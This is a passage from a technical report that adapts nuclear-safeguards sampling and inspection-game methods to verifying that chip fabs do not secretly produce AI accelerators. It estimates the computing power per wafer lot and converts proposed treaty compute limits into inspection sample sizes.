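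A sampler can reach the same division without guessing p. *Screen Before You Add* (2026), a paper about combining AI models, considers a sampler who knows only the lowest and highest possible value of an item in each stratum. The variance within a stratum is then largest when half its items are at each extreme. The paper shows that Neyman allocation based on these worst-case variances minimises the largest possible variance of the estimate, apart from rounding and a required initial sample. For a lot worth either nothing or vₕ, the worst-case standard deviation is about vₕ/2, so nₕ is again proportional to Nₕvₕ.

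This supports the rule for estimating a total, but a sensible operator would mislabel only as many lots as it needed. The worst case for an estimate, in which half the lots in every stratum are mislabelled, is easy to detect, because inspectors who opened ten lots at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one mislabelled lot.

Several statisticians have treated allocation as a game against an opponent. Muhammad, Hussain and Shoukry (2016), in *Multivariate Multi-Objective Allocation in Stratified Random Sampling*, cite versions from 1959 and 1963. In their game, a sampler decides how many items to draw from each stratum, and an adversary then picks the items that make the estimate look as unreliable as possible. They tried it on the marks of 20 students, 11 from other universities and nine from their own. Sampling an outside student cost twice as much, and the sampler's best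 choice within the budget was six outside students and three from their own university.

That adversary has a power no fab operator should have, because inspectors would draw the lots themselves. It also cannot decide which lots are false, which is the power that matters most in a fab. Its payoff doesn't fit a search either, because an operator hiding accelerators cares only whether inspectors open one of the mislabelled lots, not whether their estimate is precise. Dividing inspections in proportion to Nₕvₕ may still work well against such an operator, but to find out, inspectors would have to calculate the chance of detection instead of the variance.

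## Allocating inspections to detect hidden production

Nuclear inspectors use a sampling rule designed for detection rather than estimation. For each stratum, they calculate the smallest number of falsified items an operator would need to reach the goal quantity, then check enough items to be likely to find at least one of them. In a fab, this rule often divides inspections among strata in nearly the same way as sampling in proportion to Nₕvₕ, the number of lots in a stratum times the value per lot. Under this rule, an operator who knows the plan gains almost nothing by choosing where to hide accelerators or by spreading them over several strata.

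### From a goal quantity to a number of lots

Inspectors must choose two numbers before they start. The first is the goal quantity M, measured here in the same units as value per lot, so M = 10 represents the AI computing power of ten leading-edge lots. The second is β, the probability they will accept of detecting none of the hidden production when the operator has hidden M. The detection probability is then 1 − β.

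A sensible β depends partly on how much the operator has to gain from cheating. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) compares the gain from undetected cheating with the loss from being caught. In its simplest model, the inspected state complies if β is less than 1/(1 + gain/loss). Deterring cheating therefore requires a β below 50% if the gain equals the loss, and below 5% if the gain is 19 times the loss.

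Suppose stratum h has Nₕ lots worth vₕ each. An operator who hides the whole goal quantity there needs M/vₕ mislabelled lots. If inspectors open nₕ lots, all the mislabelled ones escape with a probability of about (1 − nₕ/Nₕ)^(M/vₕ). Setting this equal to β and solving for nₕ gives:

nₕ = Nₕ(1 − β^(vₕ/M))

The IAEA (1982) published this formula in a technical manual, with kilograms of uranium or plutonium in place of computing power. In one example, a store has 360 items containing 0.375 kg of plutonium each, the goal quantity is 8 kg, and β is 5%, so inspectors should check 48 items.

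If a fab stratum contains 2,000 lots and the operator would need 20 lots to reach the goal, vₕ/M is 1/20. With β = 0.05, the sampling fraction is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. That comes to 278.2 lots, which inspectors would round up to 279.

The formula assumes that each mislabelled lot escapes inspection independently of the others. This slightly overstates the number of lots to inspect, because inspectors never open the same lot twice. An exact calculation gives 277 lots. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact method saves at most three samples in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

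The table shows the sampling fraction for several goal quantities and values of β.

| Mislabelled lots needed to reach M | β = 50% | β = 10% | β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% | 36.9% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 20.6% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

When the operator needs many lots, the sampling fraction is close to (vₕ/M) × ln(1/β). For β = 5%, the logarithm is about 3, so inspectors can estimate the fraction by dividing 3 by the number of lots needed. That gives 3% for 100 lots, which is almost exact, and 15% for 20 lots, which is slightly high. In this range, a stratum whose lots are worth twice as much gets about twice the fraction.

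### Why it doesn't help to spread the lots around

The formula assumes that the operator puts the whole goal quantity in one stratum. An operator might instead hide a little in each stratum, too little for inspectors to be likely to find. The IAEA manual addresses this possibility with a short proof.

Suppose the operator hides an amount Mₕ in stratum h, which takes Mₕ/vₕ lots. Under the rule, each of those lots escapes with probability β^(vₕ/M), so the chance that inspectors miss all of them is:

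(β^(vₕ/M))^(Mₕ/vₕ) = β^(Mₕ/M)

The value per lot has cancelled out. Inspectors draw the samples from different strata independently, so the overall chance of missing everything is the product of these terms, which means the exponents add up:

chance of missing everything = β^(M₁/M + M₂/M + ...) = β

The last step follows because the hidden amounts add up to M. If an operator hides a quarter of the goal quantity in each of four strata, inspectors have a 47% chance of missing it in any given stratum but only a 5% chance of missing it in all four.

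The manual illustrates this with a uranium fuel plant that has seven strata and a goal quantity of 1,500 kg. The rule gives sample sizes from three items in one stratum to 475 in another. For three ways of dividing the 1,500 kg, the chance of missing everything is 4.4%, 4.9% and 4.3%. All three are below 5% because inspectors round each sample size up.

Inspectors should apply the formula even to strata that are too small to hold M. In the earlier example, with a goal quantity of 100 lots and products of 54 lots each, planning for each product alone required no inspections. The formula gives 1.6 lots per product, which rounds up to two. An operator who had mislabelled 50 of a product's 54 lots would have less than a 1% chance of getting past that product's two inspections.

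For a small stratum, the formula can require more inspections than the goal quantity alone would justify. If a stratum has 30 lots and the operator would need 20 of them, the formula gives five inspections, but three would be enough to catch an operator who mislabelled all 20. With only three, however, an operator who hid a quarter of M there and the rest in a large stratum would have about a 6% chance of escaping detection instead of 5%. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, derived smaller samples that avoid this problem for a related type of nuclear measurement. Under his method, detection still depends only on the total amount falsified, however the operator divides it.

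### The best plan to announce

Suppose inspectors publish the number of lots they will open in each stratum, and the operator reads the plan before deciding where to cheat. For each stratum, the operator can calculate the chance of escaping detection if it hides all of M there. If one stratum offers a better chance than the others, the operator will hide all of M in it, because splitting M between strata gives a chance between the best and the worst.

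The inspectors' chance of catching the operator is therefore their chance of detection in the weakest stratum. They can raise it by moving inspections there from stronger strata until the chance of detection is the same in every stratum, as it is in the plan the rule produces.

This argument requires every stratum to be large enough to hold M. If one is too small, the rule still limits the chance of missing everything to about β, but inspectors might need slightly fewer visits than it prescribes.

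The fab in the earlier example has 200 leading-edge lots worth 1 each and 800 older lots worth 0.25 each. If M is 10, the operator needs ten leading-edge lots, 40 older ones or a mixture to reach that total. With β = 5%, the rule requires inspecting 52 leading-edge lots and 58 older ones. The table compares the rule's exact detection probabilities with those from inspecting 11% of each stratum, which also takes 110 inspections.

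| Mislabelled lots | Rule (52 leading-edge, 58 older) | Equal fractions (22 leading-edge, 88 older) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 leading-edge | 95.5% | 69.7% |
| 5 leading-edge and 20 older | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| 40 older | 95.4% | 99.2% |

If inspectors announced equal fractions, the operator would use the leading-edge line and they would have about a 70% chance of catching it.

With only 100 inspections, Neyman allocation for lots of unequal value gave 50 to each stratum. The detection rule gives 48 to the leading-edge stratum and 52 to the older one. The lowest detection probability in either stratum is 92.9% with the equal split and 93.7% with the detection rule, so the simpler equal split works nearly as well. The gap would be wider if the operator needed only two or three lots to reach M.

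Announcing the inspection plan can deter cheating. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes the inspector as a leader who commits to a strategy before the other side acts. Avenhaus gives an example in which inspectors sometimes raise false alarms. If the inspected state has to guess whether inspectors will check at all, it cheats some of the time. If the inspectors instead credibly promise to check, and use a strict enough test, the state's best response is to comply.

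Inspectors should announce only how many lots they will open, because an operator who could predict which ones would hide accelerators in the others. Avenhaus describes a similar problem with ticket inspections in Munich, where fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. He thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the checks began.

### What changes if some lots take longer to inspect

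Under Neyman allocation, inspectors open fewer lots in a stratum where each inspection takes longer. To detect hidden production, however, they should keep the ratios almost unchanged and accept a higher β if they are short of time, because the operator would be more likely to escape detection in the slow stratum if they cut back there.

Suppose a leading-edge lot takes four hours to inspect and an older one takes one hour. Opening 52 leading-edge lots and 58 older ones would take 266 hours. If inspectors had only half that time, they should open about 26 leading-edge lots and 28 older ones. Their chance of failing to detect the goal quantity would rise from 5% to about 24%, still nearly the same in both strata.

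The IAEA manual reaches the same conclusion about costs from game theory. The operator chooses which items to falsify so that inspectors are least likely to find any, and the inspectors choose the sample sizes that give them the best chance despite this. If all inspections cost the same, the solution divides them in proportion to Nₕvₕ, and the total number satisfies:

β = (1 − M / (sum of Nₕvₕ over all strata))^(total inspections)

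This looks different from the first rule but gives similar numbers when M is a small part of everything the operator could hide and a single item is a small part of M. For the two largest strata in the uranium plant, the game-theoretic solution gives 479 and 477 items, and the simpler rule gives 470 and 475. The small fab fits these conditions less well. The game-theoretic solution needs 119 inspections there, divided about equally, while the simpler rule needs 110.

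The formula also shows how the operator would cheat in this game, though the manual leaves this out as of no interest to the inspector. The fraction inside the brackets is the share of lots the operator would mislabel if it mislabelled every stratum at the same rate. In the fab it is 10/400, or 2.5%, which means five leading-edge lots and 20 older ones. Every lot that inspectors open then has the same 2.5% chance of being mislabelled, so they gain nothing by moving inspections from one stratum to another. Applying Neyman's formula to hidden accelerators required assuming that the operator mislabels the same share of every stratum, and in this game it has a good reason to do so.

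If inspections take longer on one line than on the other, the inspectors' ratios stay the same but the operator's choice changes. If a leading-edge lot takes four hours to inspect and an older one takes one hour, the operator would mislabel 4% of the leading-edge lots and 1% of the older ones, or eight lots of each. The slower inspections make it worth hiding more on the leading-edge line, but inspectors should not respond by checking that line less.

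Avenhaus, who helped prepare the manual, later summarised an arms control analysis of stratified inspections. It found that inspectors should put more effort into strata where cheating is more profitable, and that cheating is also concentrated there. The manual's equal-cost solution likewise assigns more inspection effort to those strata. The operator falsifies the same share of labels in every stratum, but each false label on a leading-edge lot hides more computing power. Cheating is therefore concentrated in those strata when measured by hidden computing power, but not when measured by the share of false labels.

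*Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) describes another assumption behind this kind of sampling, that inspectors never mistake a correct item for a false one. This is reasonable if the difference is obvious. In a fab, however, inspectors might initially mistake a correctly declared server processor for an accelerator, or find a clerical error in a lot number. They would need a more careful second test before accusing the operator.

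### A weak point in an enrichment plant

Separate inspection plans for each stratum can leave a weak point if an operator combines strata. Bevill and colleagues illustrate this with an enrichment plant, using invented numbers that are meant to be realistic. Inspectors measure 29 of the depleted cylinders, 44 of the enriched ones and 64 of the natural ones, using three methods of differing precision.

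An operator taking the whole goal quantity from one stratum does best with natural uranium, where the detection probability is 13.2%, compared with at least 15.5% in the other two strata. But the best combination uses no natural uranium. It takes 0.798 of the goal quantity from the enriched cylinders and 0.202 from the depleted ones, which lowers the detection probability to 11.2%.

The reason is that cylinders come in whole numbers. The goal for enriched uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235, and each enriched cylinder holds 60 kg, so taking the full amount from the enriched stratum means tampering with two cylinders. The operator instead takes 59.8 kg from one cylinder and makes up the difference with depleted uranium. Inspectors have an 8.8% chance of detecting the first theft and a 2.6% chance of detecting the second.

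This is consistent with the proof that splitting is useless, because that proof applies when inspectors set every sample size by the rule. The rule uses M/vₕ without rounding up, which gives 1.25 enriched cylinders instead of two. If every test were perfect, the detection probability for the enriched stratum would then be 10.9%, close to the 11.2% that the operator achieves by combining strata. Inspectors who plan for two whole cylinders will overestimate their chances of detection. In a fab, the difference would be small if M amounted to 20 or more lots and larger if it amounted to only two or three.

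In a second example, with four plutonium strata, inspectors sample a much larger share of the items. They have at least a 90.8% chance of detecting the theft of the whole goal quantity from any single stratum, but only an 84.6% chance if the thief splits the theft among strata in the way that is hardest to detect.

Finding the operator's best combination can take a lot of computing. The detection probability jumps whenever the operator has to tamper with another item, and it also changes as smaller thefts become harder to measure. An ordinary optimisation program, which looks for small improvements, may stop at a combination that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

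The simplest approach is to try every combination. Bevill and colleagues considered 100 possible amounts for each of the three enrichment strata. After they dropped some redundant amounts, 810,000 combinations remained, and the calculation took 15 seconds. But a fab with five process-flow strata, each divided into four product groups, would have 20 strata and up to 100²⁰ combinations, far too many for any computer to check.

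Dynamic programming avoids most of this work by adding one stratum at a time. The program first combines two strata and, for each total amount stolen, keeps only the split that inspectors are least likely to detect. It then combines these results with a third stratum, and so on. It can discard the other splits because the overall chance of escaping detection is the product of the chances for each stratum. If one way of taking a given amount from the first two strata is safer for the operator than another, it remains safer whatever the operator takes elsewhere.

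On the enrichment example, dynamic programming found the same answer in less than 0.3 seconds, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of strata. It still tests only the amounts on its list, so it can miss a split that is slightly harder to detect and therefore overstate the detection probability. In the plutonium example, the calculated probability fell from 90.8% to 84.6% as the researchers made the list finer.

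Fab inspectors could use the simple rule to draw up a plan and then run a search like this to look for weak points. Bevill and colleagues suggest also moving inspections between strata to raise the combined detection probability.

### When some lots are worth more than others

The rule assumes that every lot in a stratum has the same value, but lots can differ even on one process flow. Some have fewer wafers than others, and some have process options better suited to accelerators. An operator who knows which lots are most valuable will use those for hidden production and need fewer of them.

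Suppose the 2,000 lots in the earlier example have an average value of M/20, but 500 are worth twice the average and 1,500 are worth two-thirds of it. The operator can reach the goal with ten of the more valuable lots instead of 20 average ones. If inspectors open 279 lots at random, their chance of catching the operator falls from 95% to 78%.

To be cautious, inspectors could treat every lot as if it had the higher value, but they would then have to open 518 lots. If they divide the stratum in two, the rule requires them to open only 273, made up of 130 of the 500 valuable lots and 143 of the other 1,500. This restores the 95% detection probability with slightly fewer inspections than the original plan.

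IAEA statisticians have studied the same problem with nuclear material. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the assumption that all items in a stratum have equal weights is usually somewhat wrong. If the weights cluster around a few values, dividing the stratum is a natural remedy. For weights scattered more generally, they work out how to adjust the sample size for both the average weight and the scatter.

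Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, treated each item's weight as random and assumed that the operator would empty as few items as possible. The number of items the operator must empty then varies, and so does the sample size needed to catch the operator. Inspectors who plan with the average weight therefore know only the average detection probability over many such strata, and the probability for a particular stratum may be lower.

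Fab inspectors would have similar difficulty estimating value per lot before seeing the wafers. They could at least ask how many wafers each lot contains and put small lots in a separate group.

### Tests that miss some mislabelled lots

Inspectors may open a mislabelled lot and fail to recognise it. If they recognise such a lot with probability a, each mislabelled lot escapes with probability 1 − a × nₕ/Nₕ. The rule becomes:

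nₕ = Nₕ(1 − β^(vₕ/M)) / a

In the stratum of 2,000 lots, inspectors who recognise 80% of the mislabelled lots they open need 348 inspections instead of 279. If they recognise only half, they need 557. Each stratum can have its own value of a, and the exponents still add, so the operator gains nothing by splitting M across strata. But if the formula gives more lots than the stratum contains, inspectors cannot reach their target even by opening every lot, and they need a better test.

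The correction works only if inspectors have a separate chance of recognising each mislabelled lot. In a fab, the operator might use the same disguised design in all 20 mislabelled lots. An inspector who misunderstands the design in the first lot would probably misunderstand it in the other 19. If the disguise has a 20% chance of working, inspectors cannot raise their detection probability above 80%, however many lots they open. They would do better to have a second team examine the design independently.

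Nuclear inspectors also have to consider that the operator may steal material in a way that their instruments have trouble detecting. *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021) describes a storage pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each a bundle of 96 fuel pins. The operator can reach the goal quantity by emptying four assemblies, taking 28 pins from each of 14, or taking two pins from each of 192. Inspectors check 100 assemblies with three instruments that differ in how well they detect missing pins. They are unlikely to pick any of four empty assemblies, but will probably pick several of the 192 and may not notice that two pins are missing from each.

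Because exact formulas become complicated with several instruments and types of theft, Annadevula and colleagues simulated many random inspections and averaged the results. Their program adds batches of simulations until the error in the detection probability is small enough. They also show how to combine the detection probabilities of several strata and calculate the error in the combined figure.

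The IAEA manual combines a quick test with a precise one to detect partial thefts. In the uranium plant's largest stratum by weight of sampled feed, for example, inspectors might check 470 of 12,000 items with a rough instrument that detects only thefts of more than a fifth of an item. An operator who stays below that limit has to tamper with five times as many items as one who steals whole items, so inspectors need to measure only 96 items precisely.

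Fab inspectors could combine a quick check of many lots with a thorough examination of fewer. A quick check of die size and layout might recognise a full-strength accelerator but miss a disguised chip with at most a fifth of the computing power. In the stratum of 2,000 lots, inspectors would make the quick check on 279 lots and examine the circuits thoroughly in 60. The operator would need at least 100 lots of the disguised chip to reach M, so the 60-lot sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

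### What inspectors can conclude if they find nothing

Suppose inspectors open 52 leading-edge lots and 58 older ones in the example fab, and every lot matches its label. If the operator had hidden accelerators worth ten leading-edge lots or more, the chance of this result would have been less than 5%. The inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the hidden production is worth less than ten leading-edge lots.

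This upper bound applies to both strata together. It is stronger than calculating a 95% bound for each stratum alone, which would give limits of nine mislabelled leading-edge lots and 38 older ones. Added together, those limits would allow hidden production worth 18.5 leading-edge lots, but a fab with that many mislabelled lots in both strata would have only about a 0.3% chance of passing.

The bound depends on both the number of inspections and how inspectors divided them among the strata. If they had opened 11% of each stratum and found nothing, they could have ruled out only totals of 25 or more mislabelled leading-edge lots. For any plan that departs from the rule, inspectors should find the largest hidden total that had at least a 5% chance of escaping detection, checking every way the operator might have split it among the strata. Imperfect tests also raise the bound. Under the original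 plan, inspectors who recognise only 80% of the mislabelled lots they open could rule out about 13 or more on the leading-edge line, instead of ten or more.

The chance that the operator is honest depends on what the inspectors believed beforehand, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance of honesty. If they thought there was a 10% chance that the operator had hidden exactly M and a 90% chance that it had hidden nothing, a clean result would reduce the 10% to about 0.6%. If they had started at 50%, it would fall to about 5%.

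Inspectors can also treat separate years like separate strata, so evidence from clean results accumulates over time. Suppose inspectors use the same sampling fractions every year and an operator hides a quarter of M in each of four years. The operator has a 47% chance of passing each annual inspection but only a 5% chance of passing all four. By the time inspectors find a mislabelled lot, however, accelerators from earlier years may already be in use. An agreement would therefore have to specify both the goal quantity and how quickly inspectors should be able to detect it.

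## What hidden production is worth in each stratum

To use the nuclear detection rule in a fab, inspectors would have to estimate how much AI computing power an operator could get from one lot in each stratum, and how much total hidden computing power would matter. Published chip data allow rough estimates of both. One 5 nm-class lot could yield about 1,000 accelerators as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. A 7 nm-class lot could provide a third to a half of that computing power, and a 28 nm lot perhaps a twentieth.

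### From a lot of wafers to working accelerators

The calculation starts with die size. A standard scanner exposes 33 by 26 mm at a time, and *CATCH* (2025), a paper on the cost of multi-die chips, treats the resulting 858 mm² as the limit for a single die. The H100's die is close to that limit, at 814 mm².

A common approximation for the number of whole dies of area A on a wafer of diameter d is:

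dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second allows for the incomplete dies around the wafer's edge. For an 814 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the terms are 86.8 and 23.4, which leaves 63 dies.

The true number may be higher. Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI chips, counts 72 full dies per wafer for a chip like the H100, and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives the same figure. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) tests several such formulas against exact counts for dies of different areas and shapes, and provides coefficients that make them more accurate. Inspectors should worry more about estimates that are too low, because if they undervalue each lot, they will think the operator has to hide more lots than it does and will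 inspect too few.

Some dies don't work. At the defect rate that Cerebras reports for TSMC's 5 nm process, about 0.001 per mm², an H100-sized die has 0.8 defects on average. If every defect ruined a die, only 44% would survive. But accelerators consist of many identical cores, and a designer can include spares and switch off the faulty ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, puts typical yields for advanced dies at 50% to 85%, with larger dies at the lower end. It estimates that 95% to 99% of chips then survive the more mature form of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. A lot of 25 wafers therefore gives:

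accelerators per lot = 25 × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield / dies per accelerator

With 63 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%, that is about 1,070 H100s. The most pessimistic figures above give about 750, and the most optimistic about 1,500.

Du, Huang and Zardini (*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, 2026) criticise chip designers for reducing uncertain manufacturing results to a single estimate, and treat the probability of success as an explicit choice. Inspectors could likewise pick a value per lot that they think an operator has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

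### Computing power by process node

Accelerators differ in speed, so inspectors need a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, so the average chip will match about 3.9 H100s. Blackwell chips have two large dies, and if the other chips shipped that year do too, each die has about the computing power of two H100s. The H100 and Blackwell both come from TSMC's 5 nm generation, so much of the gain over the H100 comes from better design.

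For the 7 nm class, the best data are on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm². TSMC made many of these dies on its 7 nm process. Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026 imply that each 910C is worth about 0.8 H100s. The newer Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100 and has two dies of about 400 mm², which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes on its 7 nm-class process.

Huawei probably chose smaller dies because of SMIC's yields. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. About 35% of 400 mm² dies would work.

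The table applies the formula to these designs, with a packaging yield of 97% throughout. The die yields are assumptions.

| Accelerator | Dies per wafer | Die yield | Dies per accelerator | H100-equivalents per lot | Relative to an H100 lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2026 average (3–5 nm class) | 63 | 70% | 2 | 2,100 | 1.9 |
| H100 (5 nm class) | 63 | 70% | 1 | 1,070 | 1 |
| Ascend 910C (TSMC, 7 nm class) | 80 | 70% | 2 | 540 | 0.5 |
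| Ascend 950 (SMIC, 7 nm class) | 143 | 35% | 2 | 310 | 0.3 |

The value of 0.25 that earlier examples gave to older lots is therefore about right for a 7 nm-class line, if the operator has the best current designs for its leading-edge line.

Transistor density explains much of the difference between nodes. TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, and SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million. A 28 nm process fits far fewer, and each operation takes more energy. Nobody designs leading accelerators for 28 nm today, so any value assigned to a 28 nm lot is a guess. If one is worth 0.05 of a leading-edge lot, an operator would need 200 of them to match ten leading-edge lots, along with many more packages and a larger electricity supply.

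A value of 0.05 per lot is small, but inspectors should not treat it as zero. Google's first AI accelerator, which it began using in 2015, was a 28 nm chip, although it could run trained models but not train new ones. A chip designed for one narrow task might be worth more than 0.05. Inspectors who open 1.5% of a 28 nm stratum have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 200 hidden lots. If the true value per lot is 0.15, the chance is still about 63%.

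### From a treaty limit to a number of lots

Proposed agreements set limits in computing power rather than lots. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Some proposals cap the speed of a group of chips in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. An H100 performs about 989 trillion (roughly 10^15) 16-bit operations per second, so inspectors can convert a speed limit into H100s and then into lots.

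The table does this for three speed limits and for the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The last column gives the share of leading-edge lots inspectors would have to open for a 95% chance of detection, assuming they recognise every accelerator.

| Limit | Proposal | H100s | H100 lots | Share of lots to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP per second, prohibited above this | *Keep the Future Human* | 101,000 | 95 | 3% |
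| 10^19 FLOP per second, prohibited above this | *A Narrow Path* | 10,100 | 9.5 | 27% |
| 10^18 FLOP per second, licence needed above this | *Keep the Future Human* | 1,010 | 0.9 | about 95% |
| 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | under half a wafer | sampling cannot work |

Sampling lots is a reasonable way to enforce the first limit, but it takes a lot of inspection to enforce the second. One mislabelled lot is enough to break either of the other two, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every lot or every wafer. If the operator used the newest designs instead of copying the H100, each lot would be worth about twice as much. The second limit would then correspond to about five lots, and inspectors would have to open 46% of the total.

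Other limits apply to the total computation used to train a model. To convert these into a number of chips, inspectors also have to assume how long the training lasts. The figures here assume that the chips run at 40% of their top speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which one lot of H100s could reach in 27 days. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which the same lot could perform in about 109 days. The two proposals with a much higher limit of 10^27 FLOP would require about 270 lots to reach it in 100 days, or 75 lots in a year.

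Inspectors could also base the goal quantity on what other methods are likely to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can mostly detect data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts), but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They think a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could also escape notice if its owner actively hides it. With a goal quantity of about ten H100 lots, fab inspectors would therefore look for roughly the amount of hardware at which satellites start to miss data centres.

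Baker used a similar range in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assuming that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. That is about 9 to 94 lots of H100s. But 10,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of their top speed would perform about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft, so his range suits a looser agreement.

The goal quantity largely determines how many inspections inspectors would need to do. Epoch AI's estimates of global supply add up to about 3.8 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025, or 153,000 full lots. The four largest designers of AI accelerators used about a tenth of them. With a goal of 9.5 lots across all the world's fabs, inspectors would have to open 27% of the remaining 138,000 lots, or about 37,000 a year. With a goal of 95 lots, they would have to open about 4,300. For comparison, Baker estimated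 that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, but many of those checks are probably much quicker than identifying the circuits on a wafer.

### Memory, packaging and the missing order

Leading accelerator designs need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as a logic die. According to Epoch AI, memory accounts for 63% of accelerator component costs, and the logic die for only about 13%. Epoch AI also found that in 2025 the four largest designers took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Anyone trying to build millions of accelerators in secret would therefore have had more trouble finding memory than wafers.

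Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC and then faced a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, as The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* describes. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that the dies were enough for 800,000 single-die Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs. Huawei used the dies in production over two years, so an operator could hide dies first and look for memory later.

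Huawei also found a way to use dies without HBM. One version of the Ascend 950 has the same computing die as the HBM version but probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. That memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the HBM version. Huawei sells the slower version for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. A shortage of HBM therefore reduces what a hidden die is worth, but not to zero.

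For a goal of about ten lots, memory is hardly an obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so 10,100 of them would need about 50,000 stacks of 16 gigabytes each. That is 0.4% of the 13 million such stacks that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies stockpiled before US export controls on HBM took effect. If a packaging wafer holds about 25 H100s, the operator would need about 400 wafers, which TSMC could process in a few hours at its end-of-2025 capacity.

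Inspectors should therefore not discount value per lot just because memory is scarce. They could, however, also check the memory and packaging plants, as the online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest. If independent checks there had a 50% chance of exposing an operator who hid 10,100 H100s, fab inspectors could accept a 10% chance of missing the hidden chips, since the operator would have only a 5% chance of getting past both sets of checks. Fab inspectors would then have to open 22% of the leading-edge lots instead of 27%.

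The sales a fab would lose by leaving a customer's order unfilled are a weak deterrent to hidden production. Epoch AI's median price for a 5 nm wafer is $17,500, so a fab that used ten of a phone maker's lots for accelerators would lose about $4.4 million in sales. MIRI's researchers put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 H100s would be worth more than $300 million.

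The phone maker's complaint could be a bigger problem for the fab. With 110 mm² dies and a 90% yield, the phone maker would be missing about 130,000 processors. The fab could run ten replacement lots if it had free machines, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that leading-edge fabs ran close to capacity in 2024 and 2025. A half-idle older line could run the extra lots without anyone noticing.

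The risk that a customer will complain makes cheating on a busy line riskier, and perhaps less likely, but the ten lots of hidden accelerators would provide just as much computing power. Inspectors should assess the likelihood of cheating separately from the value of the hidden accelerators, because an operator can avoid the complaint by colluding with the customer.

### Does value follow the process or the product?

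Evidence from SMIC and TSMC supports valuing lots by process flow instead of declared product. Patel and colleagues reported that SMIC uses 7 nm-class processes to make both the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor, and the Ascend 910B accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone uses more of TSMC's 3 nm-family wafers than the four big accelerator designers combined. Giving phone lots a low value would exempt much of the capacity that could make the best accelerators.

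Yield complicates the argument, because a process can be good enough for phone processors but poor for large accelerators. With the defect density in Epoch AI's SMIC example, a wafer would have only about eight working dies of 800 mm². A designer who switched to 400 mm² dies would get about 50, with three times as much working silicon. Inspectors should therefore value a flow by the best design an operator could run on it, which may use several small dies instead of one large one.

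### Extra checks where cheating would gain more

Inspectors might sample a stratum heavily because each lot there would give a cheating operator a lot of computing power, or because they think cheating is more likely there. The computing power per lot depends on physics and chip design, but the likelihood of cheating is the inspectors' judgement about an operator who can act differently than they expect.

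US nuclear facilities have long acted on the first reason. In *Sampling Strategies for Physical Inventories and Confirmation/Verification Measurement Programs*, Rivers defines "graded safeguards" as putting more emphasis on more important material. He suggests doing this through stratified sampling or by giving larger items a higher chance of selection.

Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory applies the idea. Federal rules sort material into categories, with Category I at the top. For each category, the laboratory measures enough randomly chosen items to have 95% confidence of finding a defect if a certain percentage of the items are defective.

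| Category | Defect rate to detect | Items to measure out of 100 | Items to measure out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3% | 63 | 94 |
| II | 5% | 45 | 57 |
| III and IV | 10% | 25 | 29 |

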